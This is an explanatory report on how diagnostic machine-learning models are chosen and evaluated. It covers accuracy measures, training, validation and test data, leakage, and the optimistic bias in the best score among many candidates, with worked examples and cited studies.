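# Separating model selection from evaluation in machine-learned diagnostic models: the reasons and the costs

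## Diagnostic models, their accuracy and the three sets of data

A machine-learned diagnostic model is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a photograph of the retina or a panel of blood values, to classify the patient as having a particular disease or not. A learning algorithm fits the model's rules to the records of earlier patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. Developers usually train more than one model, because there are many algorithms, each with settings to choose, and nobody can tell in advance which combination will work best for a given disease. In *A Multiple Testing Framework for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies with Co-Primary Endpoints*, Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2020) put the usual number of candidate models at dozens, hundreds or even thousands.

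Developers have to choose one candidate model and estimate its accuracy. The usual advice, in both machine learning and diagnostic research, is to choose a single model first and then assess only that model, on patients whose data played no part in the choice. This single-model rule guards against inflated claims, because the highest score among many models is usually due partly to luck. But it also means that developers commit a whole study to a model they often had to choose using little data. If they chose badly, they cannot switch models afterwards without invalidating the statistics.

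### How a study measures accuracy

In a diagnostic accuracy study, a series of patients whom doctors suspect of having the disease undergo two procedures. The index test is the test under study, here the model's positive or negative verdict. The reference standard is the best available method of establishing who has the disease: a biopsy, say, or for a bacterial throat infection a culture that can take 48 hours. Suppose that 1,000 patients enter such a study and that 100 of them have the disease according to the reference standard. The results might look like this:

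| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 90 | 135 | 225 |
| Model negative | 10 | 765 | 775 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of non-diseased people who test negative, here 765 of 900, or 0.85. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 0.10.

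Sensitivity and specificity should be reported separately, because combining them into one figure can mislead. The model is right about 855 of the 1,000 patients, an overall accuracy of 85.5%, but a "test" that classified everyone as healthy would be right about 900 of them and find no disease. Overall accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so for a rare disease it reflects little except specificity. The two kinds of error also do different harm, as Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) point out in *Targeted test evaluation*.

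Prevalence also affects the share of positive verdicts that are correct. In the table, only 90 of the 225 positive verdicts (40%) are correct. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a model with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. Where half of the patients have the disease, 94% of the model's positive verdicts are correct. Where one patient in twenty has it, 47% are correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

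Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the developers set a cut-off above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off detects more people with the disease but also produces more false positives. Anyone can therefore reach any sensitivity by moving the cut-off, and Korevaar and colleagues call a hypothesis about sensitivity alone "usually pointless" for tests of this kind. One set of model weights with two different cut-offs also counts as two candidates, because their results differ.

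All of these figures are only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate them. Every disagreement with the standard counts as an error of the index test, so a model can never score as more accurate than the standard, even when it is. A worse problem is that when the model makes the same errors as the standard, they count as correct results. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review on software that finds inflammation around the root tips of teeth, cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. A model that agreed perfectly with that label would score 100% but miss nearly three-quarters of the disease.

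### From an estimate to a claim

The sensitivity of 0.90 in the table is an estimate, and it describes 100 particular people. The model's true sensitivity is the share it would detect among all the diseased patients on whom doctors might use it, a number that nobody ever observes. Another 100 patients might have given 87 detections, or 94, from the very same model. The standard error expresses the typical size of this chance variation. For a proportion p among n patients it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so here

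√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03.

Taking about two standard errors in each direction gives a rough 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Only the diseased patients enter this calculation. The 900 others give a fairly precise estimate of the specificity, with a standard error of 0.012. Because precision grows only with the square root of the number of patients, halving the standard error of the sensitivity would take 400 diseased patients, which at this prevalence means a study of 4,000.

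To claim that a model is accurate enough, investigators need a minimum sensitivity and specificity, fixed before the study, that the model must exceed. These minimums depend on what doctors will do with the result. Korevaar and colleagues take an example from a study by Cohen and colleagues of decision rules for children with sore throats, about 35% of whom have a streptococcal infection that calls for antibiotics. Experts wanted a sensitivity of 80 to 90%. At 85%, about 30 of every 100 children would rightly receive antibiotics. Cohen and colleagues wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children, compared with at least 60 in ordinary practice. Therefore, no more than about 10 of the 65 uninfected children could receive antibiotics, which set the minimum specificity at about 85%.

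The simplest test of such a claim is a one-sided Wald test, which Westphal and Zapf (2024), in *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons*, take as their starting point. It divides the margin over the minimum by the standard error:

Z = (estimate − minimum) / standard error.

If Z is larger than 1.645, the investigators claim success. In large samples, a model that only just equals the minimum has about a 5% chance of passing. The test is one-sided because only a result above the minimum supports the model. With a minimum sensitivity of 0.85, the model in the table has Z = 0.05/0.03 = 1.67 and narrowly passes. If it had detected 89 patients instead of 90, Z would have been 1.28 and it would have failed.

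Westphal and Zapf warn that the real risk of a false claim often exceeds the nominal risk when samples are small or the proportions are close to 0 or 1. In the example, an exact binomial calculation shows that a model with a true sensitivity of 0.85 would detect 90 or more of 100 diseased patients about 10% of the time, twice the nominal risk. Exact methods exist for single proportions and are safer with numbers like these.

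A study can also fail to confirm a model that is good enough. Power is the probability that the study confirms such a model. For the sore-throat case, Korevaar and colleagues assume a true sensitivity of 0.92 and want a 90% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.85. This requires 179 infected children. At a prevalence of 35%, the investigators must recruit about 511 children to include that many. If only 5% were infected, they would need to recruit nearly 3,600.

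Diagnostic accuracy studies normally treat sensitivity and specificity as co-primary endpoints, meaning that the study succeeds only if the model beats the minimum on both. A failure on either one is enough to make the model unfit for its purpose, and given the freedom to move the cut-off, a pass on one alone proves very little. Running two tests might seem to call for a stricter threshold on each, but here it does not. Suppose the model's true specificity is too low. A false claim then requires the specificity test to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the additional demand on sensitivity can only make it rarer. (When a study tests several models and counts any single success, this reasoning no longer holds, because each model brings its own chance of a false claim.)

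Requiring both endpoints to pass does reduce power. In the sore-throat calculation, 76 uninfected children would give a 90% chance of confirming a true specificity of 0.95. A study with exactly 179 infected and 76 uninfected children would have a 90% chance of passing each endpoint but only about an 81% chance of passing both, because the two results come from different children and are independent. In practice, the 511 recruits would include about 330 uninfected children, so the specificity would be almost certain to pass.

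Five of the decision rules that Cohen and colleagues evaluated had an estimated sensitivity or specificity below the required minimum. Another rule had estimates above both minimums, but Cohen and colleagues did not accept it because its confidence region extended below them, so the claim that it met them was not confirmed. Many investigators set no such requirement. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published diagnostic accuracy studies in which 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

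### Training, validation and test data

Model developers conventionally divide patients among three sets of data, each with a different purpose. For example, developers might have records of 2,000 earlier patients, 10% of them diseased, and plan to recruit the 1,000 patients in the table later.

They first set aside 500 of the 2,000 records, then fit every candidate model on the remaining 1,500, which are the training data. A model's accuracy on its training data is weak evidence of its accuracy on new patients, because a flexible model can nearly memorise the records it was fitted to.

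The 500 records they set aside are the validation data. The developers run every candidate on them, compare the results with the reference standard and rank the candidates. Ranking requires a rule for combining sensitivity and specificity; in their simulations, Westphal and colleagues use the smaller of the two. Choosing the cut-off and deciding when to stop training a neural network also belong at this stage. The validation data contain about 50 diseased patients, so an estimated sensitivity of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.04, and a candidate's lead of two or three percentage points over the runner-up is little evidence that it is better. The top candidate's score is also too high on average, because the developers selected it for scoring well on these same data.

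After choosing an algorithm and its settings, the developers usually refit the model on all 2,000 records, expecting the extra data to make it slightly better. This produces a new model. The validation score is for the earlier model, which was trained on only 1,500 patients, and as Baygin and colleagues note, nobody has yet assessed the refitted model independently.

The test data are used only for the final assessment. Before anyone looks at them, the developers lock the model by fixing and recording its weights, its cut-off and every step in preparing the raw data. They then run it once on the test patients and report the result. The test data may be another portion of the old records, but a stronger design takes them from an evaluation study, which produces the final accuracy claim and ideally recruits new patients for it.

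The hold-out method sets aside part of the data once. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it is unreliable with few patients. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 120 patients, of whom 20 are diseased. A random hold-out of 15% contains 18 patients, about three of whom have the disease, so one more missed case lowers the estimated sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Developers can use stratification to give the hold-out the right proportion of diseased patients, but it will still contain only three.

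Many developers prefer k-fold cross-validation when the data set is small. They divide the patients into k groups of about equal size, commonly five or ten. They fit the candidate model on all the groups but one, assess it on the group they left out, and repeat this until they have left out each group once. Each patient then contributes one prediction from a model fitted without that patient's data, and the developers pool or average the results. This makes the ranking of candidates steadier, but each candidate must be fitted k times instead of once. In the extreme case, leave-one-out cross-validation, each group is a single patient.

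The k results of cross-validation are not independent, because the training sets overlap heavily, so their spread is a poor guide to the real uncertainty. Cross-validation also assesses a procedure for building models, and the k models fitted along the way are discarded, whereas a doctor needs to know about the one model that will be in use. When developers choose a model by its cross-validation score, the winning score tends to be too high, as it does with any other selection by score. Remedies such as nested cross-validation and the bootstrap exist, but they make the analysis more complex.

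### Leakage, distribution shift and where to cut

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training or selection of a model. In its crudest form, the same patient's records appear on both sides of the split. Leakage can also occur while analysts prepare the data. Baygin and colleagues give an extreme example with 60 patients, random diagnoses and 10,000 meaningless measurements, so no model can truly do better than a coin toss. If the analyst selects the measurements that best match the diagnoses across all 60 patients before running cross-validation, the accuracy is 93.3%. If the analyst repeats the selection within each round, using only that round's training patients, it falls to 51.7%. The first figure is inflated because the test patients' diagnoses had already helped to decide which measurements each model would use. The error is easy to miss because each model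 is still tested on patients who were absent when it was fitted.

Leakage can happen even if the model is never given the test patients' diagnoses. Analysts often rescale measurements by their mean and standard deviation. If they compute these from the whole data set, the test patients' measurements slightly influence the model. The effect may be negligible in a large and uniform sample, but computing them from the training data alone takes no extra work.

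How to split the data depends on what will be new when doctors use the model. Doctors will use a diagnostic model on new patients, so all of a patient's records, including those from both eyes, every scan and every repeat blood test, should be in the same set. Otherwise the model can appear more accurate by recognising patients from its training data. Multiple records per patient also make a data set look larger than it is. Baygin and colleagues consider 600 segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people, 20 from each. If segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, the 600 segments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

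When patients are split at random, the training and test sets still come from the same hospitals and the same years. Developers who want to know how a model will perform next year can train it on earlier patients and test it on later ones. Those who want to sell it to other hospitals can hold out whole hospitals for testing. Data from three hospitals allow three useful experiments, each holding out a different hospital, but three are too few to say much about hospitals in general.

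Splitting data by date or hospital matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients used to build a model and those on whom it is tested or used. Scanners differ, laboratories use different reference ranges, and a specialist clinic sees sicker people than a family doctor. Some shifts reveal that a model has learned the wrong cue. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, mentions photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, that include a ruler beside the lesion. A model may treat the ruler as a sign of cancer, and testing it on photographs with the same rulers will not reveal the mistake.

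*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a systematic review of deep-learning models tested on data from outside their original source. Most performed worse on the outside data, and in almost a quarter of the studies performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A random split of one data set would not have revealed these drops, however carefully the developers kept the test data separate.

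### The origins of the convention, and two meanings of "validation"

The practice of holding data back is older than machine learning. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces it to educational and psychological research. In 1931 Larson split a sample at random to see how much worse a regression formula predicted for people whose data had not been used to fit it. Horst found a similar drop in 1941 when trying to predict success in marriage, and a 1951 symposium discussed "the need and means of cross-validation". Leaving out one case at a time came from work on classification in the 1960s, and Stone credits Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement of the method, in 1968.

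Early researchers in pattern recognition were less strict. They often had very few samples and designed and tested a classifier on the same ones, according to Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, as quoted in Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

Two sets of data are enough for someone who fits a single predictor. But if the held-back data are also used to choose between predictors, they no longer provide an independent assessment of the chosen one. Stone used cross-validation to make the choice, and noted that assessing it takes a "two-deep" analysis, which leaves out one case for the assessment and then leaves out further cases from the remainder to make the choice. Neural networks made the problem routine because they have many settings, and textbooks of the 1990s such as Brian Ripley's *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks* (1996) defined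 training, validation and test sets in the sense that machine learning still uses.

"Validation" already had a nearly opposite meaning in medicine. Machine-learning engineers use the word for the part of development in which they tune and choose models, while medical researchers and regulators use it for confirmation that a finished product works. The FDA draft follows the device regulations of the time, which defined validation as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. The draft asks companies not to use the word for tuning. The literature has no settled usage. A survey of papers on deep learning for medical images, *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020), found that 58.7% used the word for the tuning step alone. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models,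 defines "evaluation or test data" and notes that some people call these validation data.

Confusion over the word "validation" can make weak evidence look strong. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026), an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against antimicrobial resistance, found seven that had split a single data set at random and described the result as "external validation" or "independent". Stone disliked the word for a different reason. He thought it had "a ring of excessive confidence about it" and preferred "assessment".

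In this report, "validation data" means the data developers use to compare and choose among candidate models. "Validation" has its medical sense only in the phrase "external validation", which means assessing a finished model on patients from a different place or time than those used to develop it.

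## Why the best score among many candidates is too high

The developers in the earlier example ranked their candidates on 500 validation records, about 50 of them from diseased patients. Suppose they had 20 candidates, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90. The 20 estimates would still differ, because 50 patients are too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If the candidates' errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.97. The developers would choose that model because it happened to do well on these 50 patients, although it is no better than the other 19.

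Selection-induced optimism is the upward bias in a model's score that arises because the model was chosen for that score. Westphal and Brannath (2020), in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, call it selection-induced bias. Each candidate's score is unbiased on its own, since its errors would average to zero over many sets of patients. But the winner's score is too high on average, because candidates with lucky scores are more likely to win. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

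### The size of the bias

Suppose that M candidates all have the same true accuracy, θ, and that their scores have the same standard error, s. Each score is then

score = θ + s × Z,

where Z is that candidate's luck, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because θ and s are the same for everyone, the candidate with the largest Z has the best score. If the draws are independent,

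expected best score = θ + s × m(M),

where m(M) is the expected value of the largest of M standard normal draws. For a single candidate m is 0, so there is no bias. For 20 candidates it is 1.87.

If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 0.80 and are tested on 100 patients, the standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, so the expected best score is 0.80 + 0.04 × 1.87, or about 0.875. With 400 patients, the standard error halves and the expected best score falls to about 0.837. The same calculation works for sensitivity, with only the diseased patients counted.

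| Candidates | m(M) | Expected best score, 100 patients | Expected best score, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.862 | 0.831 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.930 | 0.865 |

The bias grows quickly at first and then very slowly. On 100 patients, the first 20 candidates add 7.5 percentage points and the next 980 add only 5.5 more. A team that tries a modest number of models is therefore not much safer than one that tries hundreds. (The normal curve overstates the bias slightly for proportions near 1, because a score of 0.90 has little room to rise. For the sensitivities in the opening example the formula gives 0.98, and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.97.)

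Some optimism is also close to certain in any one study. If the M scores are independent and each is as likely to fall below the truth as above it, at least one exceeds the truth with probability 1 − (1/2)^M. Varma and Simon (2006) make this argument in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. With 20 equally good candidates, the chance that the best score is not too high is about one in a million.

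### Shared patients and real differences

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because developers run all the candidates on the same patients. If the sample happens to include many patients with early, faint disease, every model's score suffers. This shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the luck that differs between candidates produces optimism. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

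expected best score = θ + s × √(1 − ρ) × m(M).

With a correlation of 0.75 the square root is 0.5, so the 20 models tested on 100 patients have an expected best score of about 0.837. Quadrupling the number of patients would reduce the excess in the best score by the same amount. If two models each classify 80% of patients correctly and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right in 32% of patients. At a correlation of 0.75, this happens in only 8%.

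Real differences between the candidates also shrink the bias. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the standard error of each score is still 0.04 and the errors are independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the best of 20 averages 0.893, which is 0.093 above the average candidate. True differences account for 0.03²/0.05², or 36%, of this lead, and luck accounts for the rest. The winner's true accuracy averages about 0.834, so its score is too high by 0.060, compared with 0.075 when all the candidates were equal. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split between true differences and luck for language-model systems that propose and test changes to themselves.

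Choosing the top scorer was still worthwhile, since it gained more than three points of real accuracy over a candidate picked at random. The developers' only mistake would be to take 0.893 as its real accuracy.

When one candidate is far better than the others, it is selected regardless of chance, so its score is nearly unbiased. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) examines how the bias changes as the number of cases grows. The bias builds up while the models' scores are close and becomes negligible once one model has a clear lead.

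### False claims among several tests

Inflated scores lead to false claims when investigators compare them with a minimum accuracy. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim among several tests. Suppose that ten models exactly equal the minimum, so that any claim to exceed it would be false, and that each test has a 2.5% chance of passing a model by mistake. If the tests are independent, all ten models correctly fail with probability 0.975¹⁰ = 0.776, which leaves a 22% chance of at least one false claim. At 5% per test, the chance would be 40%. Positive correlation between the models usually lowers the family-wise error rate. Whatever the correlation, the rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 25% for ten tests at 2.5% each.

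Testing only the best-scoring model does not reduce the chance of a false claim if the model was chosen using the same patients. If all ten models must reach the same minimum score, the best one passes whenever any of them would, so the chance of a false claim is still 22%.

Recruiting more patients does not help either, as Westphal and Zapf note for the ordinary Wald test. The best score is less inflated in a larger study, but the margin a model needs to pass shrinks at the same rate. Corrections for multiple testing deal with the problem by requiring a larger margin from each model.

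### Overfitting, leakage and distribution shift

Several other problems make a model perform worse in use than in development, and they are easy to confuse with selection-induced optimism.

Overfitting, in which a flexible model nearly memorises its training data, can happen with a single model, whereas selection-induced optimism requires at least two models but no fitting. If 20 doctors each use only their own experience to write a rule for recognising a disease, the rules have no fitted parameters and so cannot overfit. But if each rule is right 80% of the time, the rules' errors are independent, and a researcher tests them all on 100 patients, the highest score will be 87.5% on average. The distinction is less clear when a developer tries 50 cut-offs on the validation data. This could be called fitting one parameter or choosing among 50 candidates, and the winning score is too high under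 either description.

Leakage can also inflate the score of a single model, whereas selection-induced optimism occurs even when the datasets are completely separate. The two are harder to tell apart when a team runs 20 locked models on its test data and publishes only the highest score. None of the test patients contributed to fitting, and each score is unbiased on its own. But the test patients' diagnoses determined which model the team published, so information from the test data influenced the selection, which makes this both leakage and selection-induced optimism. The team has in effect used its test data as validation data and has no test data left.

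Both distribution shift and selection can make a model score lower at a new hospital than it did in development. Suppose its score falls from 0.875 to 0.80. Different scanners or sicker patients might be responsible, but choosing the best of 20 equally good candidates on 100 patients would produce the same drop with no change in the patients. Running the losing candidates at the new hospital too can help separate the two causes, because selection inflates the winner's score but not the average score of all the candidates. If the average stays the same and the winner falls back to it, the original lead was probably luck. A shift would usually change most of the candidates' scores, and it can raise them, whereas selection alone only inflates the winner's development score.

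Selection among many candidates and a change in patients often occur together in medicine. Westphal and Brannath describe developers who collect old records from many sources and then test the model in a study with strict entry criteria. The study's patients may differ from those in the records in age, sex or other illnesses, so a drop in the score may come both from this difference and from having chosen the model for its high score.

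### Experiments on data with nothing to find

Varma and Simon, at the US National Cancer Institute, measured the bias on artificial data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene measurements. Both classes came from the same distribution, so they knew that every model had a true error rate of 50%.

They used cross-validation to tune two kinds of classifier on each data set. Shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile, had one setting to tune. The support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes, had two. They chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, refitted the classifier on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support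 vector machine, but both were wrong half the time on new samples. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the cross-validated error was too low by over 20 percentage points.

The bias came from choosing the settings, not from selecting genes before cross-validation, because Varma and Simon selected genes afresh in each round. When they also repeated the tuning within each round, so that the held-out sample had no influence on it, the error estimate for shrunken centroids rose to 54.2%. They attribute the small excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since on random data a classifier is wrong half the time whatever the size of its training set. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from two equal classes leaves its own class in the minority, which makes the classifier favour the wrong class.

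In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) studied what happens when a researcher tries one method after another and reports the best result. They took real gene measurements from 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples, and shuffled the diagnoses so that the genes carried no information about them. Shuffling only the diagnoses preserved the natural correlations between genes, which random numbers would lack. They then used five-fold cross-validation to test 124 variants of ten common methods on each of 20 shuffled versions.

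With the diagnoses shuffled, the lowest error among the 124 variants had a median of 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. The median over all variants and shuffles was 43% for colon and 52% for prostate. Because 40 of the 62 colon samples were tumours, a rule that called every sample a tumour would be wrong only 35% of the time. The median lowest error of 31% was below even that, so the best variant in a shuffle typically seemed to have learned something from the shuffled diagnoses.

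Most of the bias came from choosing among methods. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and how they were selected, and varied only the method and a few settings, the lowest error was still 34% for colon and 46% for prostate. A developer who tunes each method correctly but reports the method that did best therefore removes only the smaller part of the bias.

They also ran the 124 variants on the real diagnoses, using between 60% and 95% of the samples. For the colon data, the lowest error stayed at about 12 to 13% across this range. Using fewer samples made the models worse, but it also made their scores noisier, which gave the luckiest variant a larger advantage. These two effects roughly cancelled, so a low best error doesn't show that the developers had enough data.

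### When selection picks a worse model

In these experiments, selection produced a false estimate but could not make the model worse, because every model was equally useless. With real data, selection can also make the model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases in which the classes did differ, and tuned a classifier step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning only fitted the classifier to peculiarities of the 64 cases.

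Cawley and Talbot found the same pattern in most of 13 benchmark data sets. They compared a simple classifier, which had one scale setting for all the measurements, with a flexible version that had a separate setting for each. The flexible version is identical to the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart-disease data set, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion, but its error on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

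Cawley and Talbot also measured how much the reported error falls when researchers tune a model once on all the data and then cross-validate it. The reported error was too low on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on a breast-cancer data set, where the reported error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. These biases are much smaller than the 12 points that Varma and Simon found for shrunken centroids, as the formulas suggest. Most of the benchmarks had hundreds of cases and a real signal, and Cawley and Talbot tuned only two settings, so neighbouring candidates made nearly the same errors. Even so, the bias was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

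Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this kind of harm in seven public collections of tuning experiments. They distinguish an inflated validation score from "overtuning", in which the search replaces its leading model with one that is actually worse. A score can be inflated without overtuning, because it may still belong to the best model. After excluding runs in which tuning had achieved almost nothing, they found no overtuning in about 60% of the rest. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. Overtuning was almost absent from one collection but occurred in more than half of the runs in two others.

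A model that scores higher on validation data can be no better than the one it replaces. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated developers who replace a model whenever a new version scores higher on validation data, and checked each replacement on data held out from the start. In five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the replacements were no better than the old model. In the collection of 12 clinical tasks, the figure was 20%. When the validation score had risen by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of the replacements were no better, compared with at most 4% when it had risen by more than two points.

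### Recent measurements of the bias

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a mistake in their own automatic model-search software, which had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result. They repeated the searches with a separate validation set and compared the best test score with the test score of the model they would have chosen using the validation data. On average, the best test score was higher by 0.11 percentage points with 2 candidates, 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80.

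A formula that assumes independent errors had predicted up to 1.30 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the discrepancy to the shared test cases, because luck that affects all candidates equally cancels out. Part of it arises because their formula uses an upper bound for m(M), which is 2.72 for 40 candidates, instead of the exact value of 2.16, and because it measures the winner's lead over an average candidate, while they measured its lead over one that was already well chosen. Although the average bias was small, it varied widely between data sets. It was zero in two-thirds of them, because both rules picked equally good models, and 3.25 points in the worst case.

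*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) likewise found that validation and test results stayed close over searches of up to 200 steps. These results come from general machine-learning benchmarks, often with thousands of test cases. The median test set in Zhang and Zhao's classification tasks had 6,000 cases, far more than most diagnostic studies can recruit.

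Medical data sets tend to be smaller, and the bias can be much larger. *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* studies models that use numerical features computed from medical scans. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing a model by ordinary cross-validation and reporting its cross-validation score overstated the AUC by up to 0.128. Repeating the cross-validation five times, which makes each score less noisy, removed only 0.018 to 0.030 of the bias.

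*Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* reports results for one model that detects tetralogy of Fallot, a heart malformation. On one split of the data its AUC was 0.829, and the average over repeated cross-validation was 0.811. When the researchers repeated the choice of the model's components and cut-off within each training set, the AUC fell to 0.787. The last drop is about as large as the variation between repetitions, so its exact size is uncertain. But in 50 rounds the procedure chose 11 different combinations of components, which suggests that the candidates were too similar to tell apart with the available patients.

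## The argument for testing one fixed model on fresh patients

Developers can avoid the optimistic bias that selection introduces by choosing a model first and then testing it on patients who played no part in the choice. The case for this, and for locking the model beforehand, rests on five claims: adopting a bad diagnostic test is worse than rejecting a good one; the chosen model's score on fresh patients is unbiased; locking the model prevents later adjustments; outsiders can confirm that a model was locked more easily than they can retrace the search for it; and fresh patients can reveal distribution shift. All five have some merit, but they support using fresh patients and fixing the models in advance more strongly than they support limiting the study to one model.

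### Adopting a bad test and rejecting a good one

Westphal and Brannath defend the usual approach by arguing that it is better to leave a good model unused than to adopt a bad one, especially where lives depend on the result. Investigators build this preference into their studies. For example, the trial of IDx-DR, an automated system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, allowed a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a system that only equalled the minimum accuracy, but up to a 15% risk of failing one that was as accurate as the trial's designers hoped.

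How much worse a false approval is depends on what doctors do with the result and on what would happen to patients without the test. In its decision on IDx-DR, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA treated missed disease as the main risk, because it could delay treatment. But the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening might still find it. A false alarm only sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway.

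Rejecting a good system would also have done harm. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. They also cite three studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Caution is therefore less justified here than for a test that decides who receives chemotherapy.

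Even where a false approval would do great harm, that harm justifies only keeping the risk of a false claim low. Investigators who test ten models can also hold their overall risk at 2.5% by using a stricter significance threshold for each model.

### Why the score on fresh patients is unbiased

Let D stand for all the development data and m for the model that the developers choose using D. The model's true sensitivity is θ(m), and its estimated sensitivity, the share of diseased test patients it detects, is θ̂(m). Suppose that the test patients are a random sample from the intended population and are independent of D. Once D is given, m is a fixed model, and each diseased test patient has a probability θ(m) of a positive verdict. Therefore

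E[θ̂(m) | D] = θ(m), and so

E[θ̂(m) − θ(m)] = E[ E[θ̂(m) | D] − θ(m) ] = 0.

The first line means that the estimate is right on average for any set of development data. The second averages over all the sets that the developers might have had. Neither line depends on how many candidates they trained or how they chose among them. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the best score on 100 validation patients averages 0.875, as calculated earlier, but the model with that score averages 0.80 on fresh patients.

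The argument also covers the hypothesis test. For any given D, a test with a 5% error rate passes an inadequate model at most 5% of the time, so the same limit holds over all possible development data. But if the test patients influence the choice of model, the proof fails at the first line, because m then depends on the test data as well as on D.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong by chance, and it applies to the model the developers chose, which may not be the best one they trained. Suppose they discard a model with a sensitivity of 0.92 and keep one with 0.84. The study will estimate the second model's sensitivity without bias, but if the required minimum is 0.85, the study will probably fail. Westphal and Brannath describe this as the danger of making correct inferences about an underperforming model. How often developers choose a worse model depends mainly on how much validation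 data they had.

The estimate is also unbiased only on average over all studies, including those that fail. For example, a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90, tested on 100 diseased patients against a minimum of 0.85, passes the Wald test if it detects at least 90 of them, which happens 58% of the time. The estimate averages 0.90 over all such studies but 0.92 over those that succeed. If companies advertise only their successful studies, readers will see inflated figures even though every study tested one locked model on fresh patients.

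### Locking the model and checking the lock

Locking the model fixes its output for each patient, so developers cannot move the cut-off after seeing the test results. But investigators can still decide which patients to exclude, which subgroup to emphasise and which measure of accuracy to report. Westphal and colleagues warn that the less investigators specify in advance, the more opportunities they have to influence the results to match their expectations.

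Suppose a locked model's performance exactly equals the required minimum in each of four separate age groups, and the investigators test each group at the 5% level. The chance that at least one group passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. To prevent this, the investigators need to specify the analysis in advance as well as lock the model.

An outsider can check that a model was fixed before testing with a dated copy of the software and evidence that the developers had not yet seen the test results. Retracing the search that produced the model is much harder because it requires a record of every candidate the developers tried, including those they abandoned. Even published analyses are often impossible to retrace. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) cites a survey of 18 quantitative papers in *Nature Genetics*. The results of ten could not be reproduced even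 in principle, although the journal required researchers to deposit their raw data.

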